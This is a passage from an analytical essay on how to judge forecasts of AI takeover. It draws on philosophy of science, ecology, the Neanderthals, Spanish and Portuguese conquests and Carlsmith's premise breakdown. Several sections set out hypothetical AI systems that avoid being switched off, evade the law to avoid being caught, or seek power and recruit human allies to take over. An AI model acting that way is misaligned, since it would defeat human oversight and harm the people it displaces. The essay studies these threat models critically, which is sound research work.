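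### Replies to Popper

People can often predict that a discovery will happen without knowing its content. In 1990, the organisers of the Human Genome Project planned to sequence human DNA within 15 years, though none of them could have written out the sequence then. They announced in 2003 that they had finished. Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of new knowledge, but a forecaster may still have good evidence about roughly when it will arrive and what people will be able to do with it.

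Popper ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. In the book's 1957 preface, which the blogger naimisha_forest quotes in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he accepted that economists can test theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions.

Others doubted that Popper had described his opponents fairly. In *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review, the philosopher Herbert Marcuse asked who had ever held the view Popper attacked, and complained that Popper gave very few references. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Richard Hudelson, who argued that Marx had not confused trends with laws, and that Popper had failed to show that laws of social development can't exist. The Marxist writer Novack, in *Understanding History*, held that history has regularities that people can know and use to foresee events.

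Scientists also often work with trends and probabilities. Demographers can estimate how many 40-year-olds a country will have in 20 years, because those people are 20 now, and only death and migration will change their number. Epidemiologists project the early growth of an outbreak, although they know the growth will slow as people become immune or take precautions. Evolutionary biologists study a history that happened only once, but they can test a general idea on many species and islands.

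Popper could accept most of this work, since the scientists who do it treat their trends as conditional. Probabilities are harder to fit into his account of science, because a 70% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. He recognised this problem in his earlier work and proposed that scientists should treat a very improbable result as a refutation. A fair coin has about a one in a million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row, so anyone who saw that happen should stop believing the coin was fair.

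Popper therefore gives readers a reason to ask which conditions a trend depends on, but not to dismiss a forecast just because it uses a trend or concerns society.

### Berlin on human choice

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, objected to determinism on moral grounds in *Historical Inevitability*, a lecture he gave in 1953 and published in 1954. In his view, if races, classes or economic forces make every event inevitable, nobody could have acted differently, and it makes no sense to praise or blame anyone. Berlin did not claim to have disproved determinism, but he argued that people who talk about inevitability do not live as if they believed in it, and that it lets them blame impersonal forces for the results of human decisions.

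The usual reply is that an action can have causes and still be a choice. Maar's *A Critical Commentary on Isaiah Berlin’s Philosophy of History* examines Berlin's assumption that a causal view of history leads to an extreme determinism with no room for free will. The historian E. H. Carr rejected this assumption in 1961, arguing that historians look for the causes of people's actions without denying that those people were responsible. For example, General von Trotha chose to order the destruction of the Herero, which killed tens of thousands of people, even though the order had causes in German colonial policy and his own career.

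A forecaster has to include people's decisions among the causes, though she does not have to solve the problem of free will. In the case of AI, company directors decide whether to train more powerful systems, and officials decide whether to let them. The claim "It is coming whatever anyone does" leaves out these decisions. If a forecaster believes that they make no difference, she should give a reason that others can check, such as that a rival company would build the system anyway.

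### Lakatos on new facts and old ones

Popper thought scientists should say in advance what observation would make them abandon a theory. The philosopher Lakatos replied that good scientists often keep a theory even when a fact contradicts it. He summarised his view in a 1973 BBC talk, now online from the London School of Economics as *Science and Pseudoscience*.

One of his examples was the discovery of Neptune. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory required. Astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling it, calculated where that planet should be, and found Neptune there in 1846. Popper regarded this as a severe test that Newton's theory had passed. Lakatos argued that if nobody had found a planet, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or some other obstacle. Something similar did happen after 1859, when Urbain Le Verrier, one of the astronomers who had predicted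 Neptune, proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, but astronomers kept Newton's theory until Einstein explained the orbit in 1915.

Lakatos therefore judged a whole research programme over time, a series of theories with the same core assumptions. In a progressive programme, researchers predict unexpected facts, and some of the predictions come true. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and it did. In a degenerating programme, researchers only add assumptions to explain facts they already know. Lakatos put Marxism in this group. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution to happen in the most industrialised country, and they found an explanation after it happened in Russia.

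Hoffman did the same on a small scale when he made an exception to the link between body weight and tuberculosis. Believers in racial struggle did it on a larger scale by treating both a shrinking and a growing Black population as support for their theory. People on either side of the AI debate can make this mistake. A believer in takeover might count an AI system's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof of deceit. A sceptic might insist that some task requires real understanding, then drop that claim as soon as a machine can do the task.

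Lakatos also asked critics to be patient with young research programmes, which might need decades to produce successful predictions. This is a good reason to keep funding research on AI takeover while its theories are immature, but it doesn't justify being nearly certain that those theories are right.

### Seven checks

These arguments and the replies to them suggest seven checks for any forecast of takeover or displacement.

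1. The forecaster defines the outcome and gives a date. "The weaker race will disappear in time" is compatible with every possible census. The date can be the end of a long period, as when seismologists estimate the chance of a large earthquake in a region within 30 years.
2. She states the conditions. Readers should be able to tell what she would expect if one of the conditions changed.
3. She describes a mechanism whose steps others can examine. A population forecast has births, deaths and migration as its steps, and a critic can accept the figures for two of them and dispute the third.
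4. She considers rival explanations of the same evidence. A high death rate is compatible with inherited weakness and with bad housing, so it supports neither over the other. To decide between them, she needs a case in which they lead to different predictions, such as Miller's comparison of soldiers who lived under the same conditions.
5. She allows for the response of the people who are supposed to be displaced. They may move, organise, fight, find treatments or pass laws. She is free to argue that all of this will fail, but she has to argue it.
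6. Her stated uncertainty follows from her method. If earlier projections made in the same way were typically wrong by 10%, she needs a good reason to claim an error of 1%.
7. She revises the forecast when evidence goes against it. She says in advance what would change her mind, and then changes her estimate instead of adding an exception.

A forecaster can pass all seven checks and still be wrong because she used bad numbers. The importance of each check varies by case. For example, a missing date matters more when a forecaster tells people to act by a certain year than when she describes what would follow from a particular experiment.

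| Check | Hoffman on Black Americans | Pew on Muslims in Europe | Yudkowsky and Soares on extinction | "AI takeover is impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and date | Extinction, with no date in the book | Share of the population in 2050 | Everyone dies, with no date | Covers all future dates, but speakers often leave "takeover" undefined |
| Conditions | Reforms that he doubted would happen | Three levels of migration | Someone builds superhuman AI with present methods | None |
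| Mechanism | Inherited weakness, which fits badly with the timing of tuberculosis | Ages, births and migration | Set out in steps, but nobody can yet test the steps about superintelligence | Often missing |
| Rival explanations | Dismissed poverty and crowding | Varied migration but not birth rates | They answer many objections, and critics dispute the answers | Treats present weaknesses of AI as permanent |
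| Response | Ignored the chance of better health among Black Americans | Includes a case with no further migration | They expect resistance to fail once superintelligence exists | Assumes that human control will always work |
| Uncertainty | "Only a question of time", without reliable birth rates | 7.4% to 14.0%, with no probabilities attached | Near certainty, based on argument | None admitted |
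| Revision | Made an exception for awkward data | Readers can replace any assumption when new counts arrive | In dispute | A takeover would refute it, too late to be of use |

Pew does best, partly because its subject was the easiest to forecast. Many of the people who will be alive in Europe in 2050 have already been born, and demographers have long experience with births and deaths. Nobody has comparable experience with machines more intelligent than humans, so even a very careful forecaster would do worse in this comparison on AI than Pew did on religion.

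Yudkowsky and Soares do much better than Hoffman on conditions and mechanism, but their near certainty is their weakest point. In their book they argue that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the path is not. They compare extinction to an ice cube melting in hot water, which is predictable even though nobody can say where each molecule will go. This is a fair point about prediction in general, but the prediction about ice is backed by a well-tested physical law and countless observations. Their critics dispute whether anything as reliable connects superintelligence with extinction.

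The flat denial does nearly as badly on the checks as Hoffman's forecast. It is very bold in Popper's sense, because a single takeover would refute it, whereas no number of years without a takeover would refute "AI will take over one day". But a takeover would refute the denial too late to help most people. Sceptics can make a much better case. LeCun's argument from gradual improvement, for example, gives others a reason they can examine. A sceptic who added a date, a low probability and the evidence that would raise it could meet most of the checks.

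### Where the comparison with racial determinism fails

Predictions of AI takeover resemble racial determinism in some respects, and a critic might conclude that they are a new form of it. Proponents of both have extended trends too far and assumed that superior ability leads to displacement. But there are also two large differences.

First, researchers can measure differences in capability between AI systems and humans directly, by giving both the same task and comparing the results. Hoffman, by contrast, inferred an inherited weakness mostly from the death rates he wanted to explain, and his figures on lung size were at best an indirect sign of it.

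Chess has an especially clear measure. Players' ratings rise when they win and fall when they lose, and a player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average, this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Magnus Carlsen reached a record human rating of 2,882 in 2014. The best chess programs are now rated around 3,600, roughly 700 points higher, which under the Elo formula means that such a program would score about 98% of the points against Carlsen at his peak. This figure is approximate because programs earn their ratings mainly against other programs. But anyone with a laptop can confirm that the programs are stronger, so the claim doesn't rest on prejudice.

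Second, a forecast of AI takeover can rest on features that engineers deliberately alter, rather than on an inherited essence. Racial determinists claimed that a fixed quality, shared by every member of a race, decided the race's future. They were wrong about the quality, and death rates changed within a few decades when conditions did. Someone who worries about AI can point instead to a system's speed, number of copies, training data and tools, without claiming that all AI systems are alike or will stay as they are now. Since people design these features, they can also change them, which is a reason to think the outcome is not fixed.

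The forecasters also recommend very different responses. Hoffman's readers could conclude that helping Black Americans was pointless. Yudkowsky and Soares predict the death of everyone, themselves included, and campaign to prevent it. This makes their forecast harder to dismiss as an excuse for mistreating the people it concerns, though it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

Winning at chess, however, does not show that a machine has the many other abilities it would need to take power from humans. Measurements of present systems are also only indirect evidence about a superintelligence that does not exist yet. A critic can therefore accept every measurement and still doubt that greater capability would lead to takeover.

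### What follows from a failed check

A forecast that fails a check deserves less confidence, but the outcome may still happen. In 1912, the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart. He had good evidence from matching coastlines, rocks and fossils, but his theory failed the check on mechanism because, as physicists soon pointed out, the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent. The continents had still moved, and in the 1960s geologists found a better explanation and accepted the idea.

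The same caution applies to AI. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 99% chance based on a single argument, and a critic shows that one step in it is unsupported. The forecaster should not drop to zero, but return to whatever probability her other evidence supports, which could be 1% or 40%. Likewise, takeover does not become likely just because a sceptic's only reason for calling it impossible turns out to be bad.

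## Does the stronger group displace the weaker one?

Hoffman, Stoddard and some of today's AI forecasters rely on the same general law, that when two groups compete, the stronger one displaces the weaker. The English writer Samuel Butler applied this idea to machines in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He predicted that machines would one day rule the world and that humans would be to them what horses and dogs are to humans, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich recall in *The Selfish Machine*. But plants, animals, extinct human species and empires have all met stronger rivals, with varying results, so a forecaster who shows that AI will be stronger than humans has not yet shown that it will displace them.

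### Russell's gorilla comparison

The best-known modern version of this argument comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The ancestors of gorillas and humans split about ten million years ago. Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people do. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) attributes this to the larger human brain and warns that humans risk creating a machine that will outsmart them in turn.

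Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* from the premises that human intelligence gives people power over other species and that people will build machines with superhuman intelligence. He concludes that people will then have to keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than they are. People might solve this problem, so his conclusion is not a forecast that they will be displaced. He comes closer to a forecast when he discusses current AI, which engineers build by giving a machine a fixed objective. Because nobody can write down everything people care about, he thinks a bad outcome is almost inevitable once such machines are capable enough. His near certainty applies only if engineers keep using this method, and he proposes that they instead build machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

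Some critics reply that "smarter than humans" means nothing, because intelligence consists of many separate abilities. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, and that this has not protected them. He is right that a species can dominate another without being better at everything, but his answer leaves open which abilities matter.

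Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they did not threaten gorillas as a species. Guns, logging, mining and a trade in wild meat endangered gorillas only in the last century or two. Large brains were not enough until people had also accumulated technology, numbers and demand for the forest's resources. AI systems might acquire the equivalents much faster, because developers train them on what humans have already learned, but a forecaster has to argue for that separately.

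Gorillas also still exist. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 because governments and conservationists decided to protect them. The comparison therefore supports a forecast of disempowerment better than one of extinction.

A shorter essay, also called *The Selfish Machine*, objects that natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas, and that an AI without that history may have no reason to want to dominate anyone. Russell doesn't think an AI needs such a history. A machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the objective once it's off.

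### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error, makes a much stronger claim. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*, he calls succession to AI or to augmented humans inevitable, for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how the world should be run.
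2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton's conclusion covers more than AI takeover. His forecast would also come true if people improved their own minds with technology and stayed in charge, or if they willingly handed over control, which he would prefer to a change imposed on them. He encourages people to welcome the succession, though he grants that it could turn out badly.

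Steps 1 to 3 are meant to establish that someone will build superintelligence. In step 2, Sutton predicts a discovery. He doesn't base this prediction on the recent success of chatbots, since he thinks the large language models behind them are a dead end. Step 1 is true, but a general lack of consensus doesn't show that governments couldn't agree to halt AI. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to run the world and still cooperated to eradicate smallpox.

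Step 4 is the general law, and it describes human society badly. Presidents, generals and billionaires owe their positions to elections, armies, inheritance, allies and luck, and they are not the most intelligent people in their countries. Sutton himself remarks in the interview that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs, and it would be strange to explain this by their intelligence. A defender can reply that humans are all similar in intelligence, and that a much larger gap would outweigh institutions and luck. That may be true, but the evidence for it is then mainly one case, the rise of humans over other animals, which cannot show that the same outcome is inevitable the next time.

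### Hendrycks on natural selection

Dan Hendrycks (2023), who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues directly from Darwin's theory in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He starts from the fact that natural selection doesn't require genes. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, it operates wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Web browsers meet all three conditions. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for Chrome, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the technology behind Chrome. AI systems meet them too, because they differ from one another, developers reuse old code and data, and companies copy whatever works.

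Hendrycks then claims that competition between companies and between armies may be strong enough to undermine safety measures, and that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. By selfish he means spreading at the expense of others, intentionally or not. For example, an AI system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "never break the law", so it may make more money.

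The evasive system could spread quickly. If a market begins with equal numbers of both systems, and companies copy the evasive one 1.2 times as often as the other in every round, it would make up 86% of the market after 10 rounds and about 97% after 20.

The same calculation gives the law-abiding system 86% if fines, inspections and wary customers lead companies to copy it 1.2 times as often. Boudry and Friederich make this objection with the example of domestication, in which farmers and breeders decided which animals would reproduce and often chose the docile ones. Domestic animals satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but nobody infers that breeding must make them dominate their owners. Boudry and Friederich add that AI companies borrow ideas from rivals and redesign systems from scratch, whereas natural selection usually works through small changes that offspring inherit from their parents.

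Hendrycks's partial answer is that buyers reward whatever looks useful to them. A breeder notices when a dog bites, but a company may not notice when its AI system gives it pleasing falsehoods. Domestication is therefore a good model for traits people can observe but a poor one for traits a system could hide. Boudry and Friederich also accept that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

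Another problem is that Hendrycks defines selfishness broadly. He says that an AI system that leaves someone jobless has often behaved selfishly, even without intending to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his argument, also counts a system as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent AI that they understand less well. By this standard, a cash machine that replaces a bank clerk is selfish. The spread of "selfish" AI might then mean only that automation is spreading, not that machines are resisting control.

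The title of Hendrycks's paper is also more certain than his argument. He writes that natural selection "may be a dominant force", accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent it, and discusses possible countermeasures at length. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* is somewhat less cautious, calling it "an unfortunate truth" that AIs will be fitter than humans.

### Competitive exclusion

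Competitive exclusion is ecologists' precise version of the idea that the stronger displaces the weaker. It holds that two species that depend on exactly the same limited resources in the same place cannot both survive there indefinitely. The Russian biologist Georgy Gause demonstrated this in the 1930s with single-celled animals in test tubes. When he fed *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum* the same bacteria, *aurelia* always drove *caudatum* to extinction. But *caudatum* survived alongside a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast at the bottom of the tube.

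The standard model of such contests comes from the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Let N₁ be the number of the stronger species and N₂ the number of the weaker. K₁ and K₂ are their carrying capacities, the numbers that the environment could support if each species lived there alone. r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which they grow when there is plenty of room. Then:

growth of N₁ = r₁ × N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − a × N₂) / K₁

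growth of N₂ = r₂ × N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − b × N₁) / K₂

The number a measures how much one member of the weaker species slows the growth of the stronger species, compared with one extra member of the stronger species. The number b measures the stronger species' effect on the weaker one in the same way. If b is 0.3, ten members of the stronger species use up as much of what the weaker species needs as three members of the weaker species would.

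Which species survive depends on whether each can increase from small numbers when the other has already filled the environment. The weaker species can if K₂ is greater than b × K₁, and the stronger can if K₁ is greater than a × K₂. If both can, they coexist. If only one can, it eliminates the other. If neither can, whichever species has a large enough head start eliminates the other.

Suppose the carrying capacities are 1000 for the stronger species and 500 for the weaker, and a is 0.5. The stronger species can always increase, because 1000 is greater than 0.5 × 500. Whether the weaker one survives depends on b.

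If b is 0.3, the weaker species can also increase from small numbers, because 500 is greater than 0.3 × 1000. Both populations stop changing when the brackets in the two equations equal zero, which gives:

N₁ = (1000 − 0.5 × 500) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 882

N₂ = (500 − 0.3 × 1000) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 235

If b is 0.6, then b × K₁ is 600, which is more than 500. The weaker species now shrinks until it disappears, and the stronger one grows to 1000.

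Between these two cases, the only change is that the two species overlap more in what they need. Their carrying capacities stayed the same, so neither became stronger or weaker. A forecaster who shows that one group is stronger therefore still has to show that the two groups depend on the same things.

However, a very large advantage can displace the weaker species even when the overlap is small. The weaker species survives only if b is less than K₂/K₁, which is 0.5 in this example. If the stronger species' carrying capacity rises from 1000 to 2000, the limit falls to 0.25, and the weaker species dies out at an overlap of 0.3. Anyone who thinks AI could multiply almost without limit can therefore accept that humans and machines have different needs and still expect AI to displace humans.

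The weaker species can also be displaced without going extinct. In the first case, it coexists with the stronger species but ends up with less than half the population it would have had alone. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not affect whether these two species coexist. Hendrycks emphasises that AI systems could reproduce far faster than humans, but in this model faster reproduction only brings the same result sooner.

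### Invasions by new species

People have moved thousands of species to new places, which amounts to a large, unplanned test of the general law. The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reviewed the results for islands in *Species Invasions and Extinction* (2008). They found that introduced predators had wiped out many native animals, but competition from introduced plants had caused few extinctions of native plants. New Zealand had about 2,065 native plant species, and roughly as many foreign ones had established themselves in the wild, yet only three native species had died out.

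Tim Doherty and colleagues (2016), in *Invasive Predators and Global Biodiversity Loss*, linked introduced predators such as cats and rats to 58% of recent extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles. A predator that eats many kinds of prey can keep eating a rare one until none are left. But competition usually weakens as the losing species becomes rarer, because the survivors compete less with each other and often hold on in places that suit the newcomer badly.

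Sax and Gaines warned that these figures might be too reassuring. A plant species can dwindle for centuries before its last member dies, so today's count may omit extinctions that are already unavoidable. Paul Downey and David Richardson made a similar argument in 2016, noting that many native plants have lost much of their range to invaders but have not yet disappeared.

Britain's squirrels show how several causes can combine. Landowners introduced the American grey squirrel in the 1870s, and it has since replaced the native red squirrel in most of England and Wales. Greys digest acorns better, which gives them an advantage in oak woods, but they also carry a virus that usually kills reds and rarely harms greys. In parts of Ireland and Scotland, reds have recovered because of the return of the pine marten, a predator that catches greys more easily than reds. Nobody could have predicted this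 recovery by comparing only the two squirrels.

### The Neanderthals

The disappearance of the Neanderthals looks like the closest precedent for one intelligent species replacing another. They lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years. In 2014, Tom Higham and colleagues dated the last Neanderthal sites and concluded that the Neanderthals had vanished by about 40,000 years ago, after sharing Europe with modern humans for 2,600 to 5,400 years.

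Even if modern humans were bound to replace Neanderthals eventually, they did not always do so when they first arrived in a region. Modern humans lived in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago, but Neanderthals occupied the area later. At Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter in southern France, Ludovic Slimak and colleagues reported in 2022 that modern humans had arrived about 54,000 years ago and that Neanderthals had then returned.

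Researchers still disagree about why the Neanderthals disappeared. Axel Timmermann, a climate scientist, simulated Neanderthals and modern humans in 2020 and could reproduce the disappearance realistically only when he gave modern humans a substantial advantage in using resources. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman had shown in 2017 that no such advantage was necessary if modern humans kept migrating out of Africa. In the simplest model of this kind, groups die out and replace each other at random, and a population's chance of being the last one left equals its initial share of the total. If modern humans made up 90% of the total at the start, they would have had a 90% chance of replacing the Neanderthals by luck alone.

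Krist Vaesen and colleagues went further in *Inbreeding, Allee Effects and Stochasticity Might Be Sufficient to Account for Neanderthal Extinction* (2019), showing in simulations that small Neanderthal populations could die out from inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and random variation in births and deaths, without competition from modern humans. These models show what could have happened, but the archaeological record is too thin to choose confidently between them.

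There is also little direct evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent than modern humans. Paola Villa and Wil Roebroeks reviewed the usual claims in 2014, including that Neanderthals lacked symbols, complex tools or a varied diet, and found that the archaeology did not support them. Neanderthals did not vanish completely either. They had children with modern humans, and most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get between 1% and 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

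Neanderthals lost their whole territory after a rival arrived. A forecaster can use this as evidence that a capable species can be replaced, but not as evidence that the more intelligent species always replaces the other.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Species usually replace each other slowly, but conquest can take only a few years. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued that small forces have sometimes seized large regions with a fairly modest advantage. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, which gave Portugal control of much of the Indian Ocean's trade.

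Kokotajlo pointed out that these men commanded a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked, and often quarrelled among themselves. The Europeans had better technology than their opponents, but this was long before the Industrial Revolution. He concluded that an AI system might not need overwhelming superiority to take over.

Historians have disputed the idea that a few Europeans defeated empires by themselves. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) stresses epidemic disease and the divisions among indigenous peoples, while accepting that steel swords gave the Spanish a real advantage. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, and tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs fought in the final siege. In Peru, Atahualpa had only just won a civil war against his half-brother. That war had followed the death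 of the previous emperor, probably in an epidemic. The Inca went on fighting from a smaller state until 1572.

Disease doesn't explain Afonso's success, because the peoples of the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same infections as Europeans. J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* (2019) argues that Europeans had no general military superiority over Asia's great powers before the industrial age. It attributes Portuguese success to holding ports and shipping routes, which mattered less to rulers whose wealth came from land, and to deferring to those rulers when necessary. A Chinese fleet drove Portuguese ships from the coast near Guangzhou in 1521, and Omani forces later took Muscat and Mombasa from Portugal.

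Kokotajlo's argument withstands much of this criticism, because an AI system might also recruit human allies, exploit their quarrels and profit from a crisis it had not caused. The people it displaced would hardly be better off because other humans had helped it. But these historians do show that the general law left out most of what decided the outcome. The Tlaxcalans, for example, ended up on the winning side although they were far weaker than the Aztecs.

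The choice of cases also matters, because other expeditions failed. Juan Ponce de León tried to settle Florida in 1521 and died of a wound he received there. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland in 1528, and only four members of his expedition are known to have reached Mexico alive. Hernando de Soto landed with more than 600 in 1539, lost about half of them, and died without conquering anything. Kokotajlo claimed only that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region. Three successes are enough to establish that, but they don't show how often it happens.

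### Choosing a reference class

A forecaster who wants a base rate for AI takeover has to decide which past cases to count. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock gives the example of Greece, which many people expected to leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, and each choice would have given a different base rate.

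The cases in this section vary even more widely:

| Reference class | Outcome | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three conquerors | Small force gains control of a large region or trade route | 3 of 3, or 100% |
| The same three, with Ponce de León, Narváez, de Soto and the Portuguese in China | The same | 3 of 7, or 43% |
| Neanderthals and Denisovans, after modern humans spread | Extinction as a separate group | 2 of 2, or 100% |
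| All mammal species since 1500 | Extinction | 96 of 6,495, or 1.5% |
| Native plants of New Zealand | Extinction | 3 of 2,065, or 0.15% |
| The seven great apes other than humans, since 1500 | Extinction | 0 of 7, or 0% |
| The same seven great apes | Endangered, mainly because of humans | 7 of 7, or 100% |

The mammal figures come from a 2018 count by Connor Burgin and colleagues. Denisovans lived in Asia and were related to the Neanderthals, and both groups left some DNA in people alive today.

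Every row is open to objection. Adding four failed expeditions lowers the rate from 100% to 43%, and searching the archives for more would lower it further. Most mammals and plants never faced a rival that wanted everything they had. The rate for apes is 0% if the forecaster counts extinction and 100% if the forecaster counts serious danger from humans, so a forecaster must choose the outcome before looking for a rate. One could also count all previous machines, none of which has taken power. Russell lists a similar argument, that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore never will, among those that "hardly merit refutation".

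Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no reference class fits AI extinction well enough to yield a probability. They examine animal extinctions, past economic transformations and deadly accidents, and find that none shows whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. They conclude that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates.

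Nobody can read a probability for AI takeover from this table, but its cases can still rule out claims of certainty. If a forecaster says that takeover is nearly certain because the stronger group always displaces the weaker, New Zealand's plants and the surviving apes are counterexamples. The Neanderthals are a counterexample to the sceptic's claim that no group has ever lost everything to a more capable newcomer. To say more than this, a forecaster has to explain which class of cases resembles AI in the respects that decide the outcome, and give a range if several classes fit well.

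### Competition and trade between humans and machines

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Blake Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other colleagues deny that the history of species gives any reason to expect extinction by AI. They accept that some species have wiped out less intelligent ones, but not that this happens "naturally". In a passage that Leonhard (2023) reposted, they conclude that AI acting on its own could not cause human extinction in any of the ways that past extinctions happened. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *A response to the Richards et al.'s The Illusion of AI's*, identifies competition for resources as one of the main points in dispute.

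Machines and people both need electricity, land and materials, though in the model's terms the overlap between them might be small, because machines don't eat and could work in deserts, under the sea or in space, where few people want to live. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, far too little to threaten anyone's survival. Farms occupy over a third of the world's land, and solar panels work best on open, sunny ground that is often good for crops too. If AI systems or their owners could always profit from more computing, they might outbid farmers for that land without being hostile to them.

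AI and humans could overlap much more in the jobs they do. Many AI companies aim to build systems that can do whatever human workers do, so engineers are deliberately increasing the overlap. An animal species that competes with another can survive by specialising in a different food. People have often adapted in a similar way by moving into new occupations, but that becomes harder if machines learn those occupations just as quickly.

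The competition model leaves out the more hopeful possibility that species help each other, as bees do when they pollinate flowers. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that humans and advanced AI might settle into this kind of mutualism, in which each side provides something the other values. The essay presents this as one of many possible comparisons, and it is hard to say how likely each is.

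David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage seems to support the hopeful view. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the stronger party does best by concentrating on the work where its lead is greatest and buying the rest. So as long as computing power is scarce, even a superintelligence might pay humans to do some tasks.

But the principle implies only that people will be better off trading than not trading, and they may still earn too little to live on. Suppose a machine can do a worker's daily job with 50 cents' worth of electricity and equipment, and companies can build as many of these machines as they like. No employer will then pay the worker more than 50 cents a day, even if her food costs ten dollars. She could grow her own food instead of trading, but only if she has land and nobody takes it from her.

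Horses were in this position in the twentieth century. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs and carts as well as ever, but tractors and lorries did the work for less than a horse cost to feed. Their numbers fell without any war against them, because farmers bred fewer and sent others to slaughter.

Unlike horses, people own land, companies and the machines themselves, and could live on the income from these even if their labour became worthless. They also vote, strike and make laws. These differences could protect them, but only while property rights are enforced and laws are obeyed, and people who own nothing would depend on others to share. A forecaster who expects trade to keep humans safe must therefore explain why the more powerful side would keep respecting human property when taking it would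 require fewer resources than trading for it.

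## Breaking the AI takeover forecast into premises

No general law about stronger and weaker groups settles whether AI will take over, so a forecaster has to argue from the particular features of AI. Such arguments usually have several steps. A reader can test one by writing out the steps as premises, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplying:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

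The result cannot exceed the lowest probability in the chain, and it falls quickly as the chain gets longer. A forecaster who is 95% sure of a conclusion that needs six premises must be, on average, about 99% sure of each premise.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to break the AI takeover forecast into premises. Carlsmith, a philosopher, then worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the early research on AI risk. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He called them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

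| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
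| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that drastically reduces the value of the future humanity could have had. Such an event could leave everyone alive, so his argument is more about disempowerment than extinction.

His first figure was a forecast of AI progress. He gave the second premise 80% because the ability to plan seemed useful for many tasks, though he allowed that collections of specialised programs might do the same work. He found the third premise the hardest to judge. Engineers select systems by how they behave in training and don't directly control the systems' goals, so flaws may stay hidden. But tests might reveal most flaws, and a company that released a dangerous system would face lawsuits and regulation. In his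 fourth figure, he allowed for earlier, smaller failures that might persuade people to be careful.

The largest jump is in the fifth premise, which goes from a trillion dollars in damage to humanity losing control of its future. A trillion dollars is about the cost of six hurricanes like Katrina, and Carlsmith cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. A society can suffer damage on that scale without losing control of its future.

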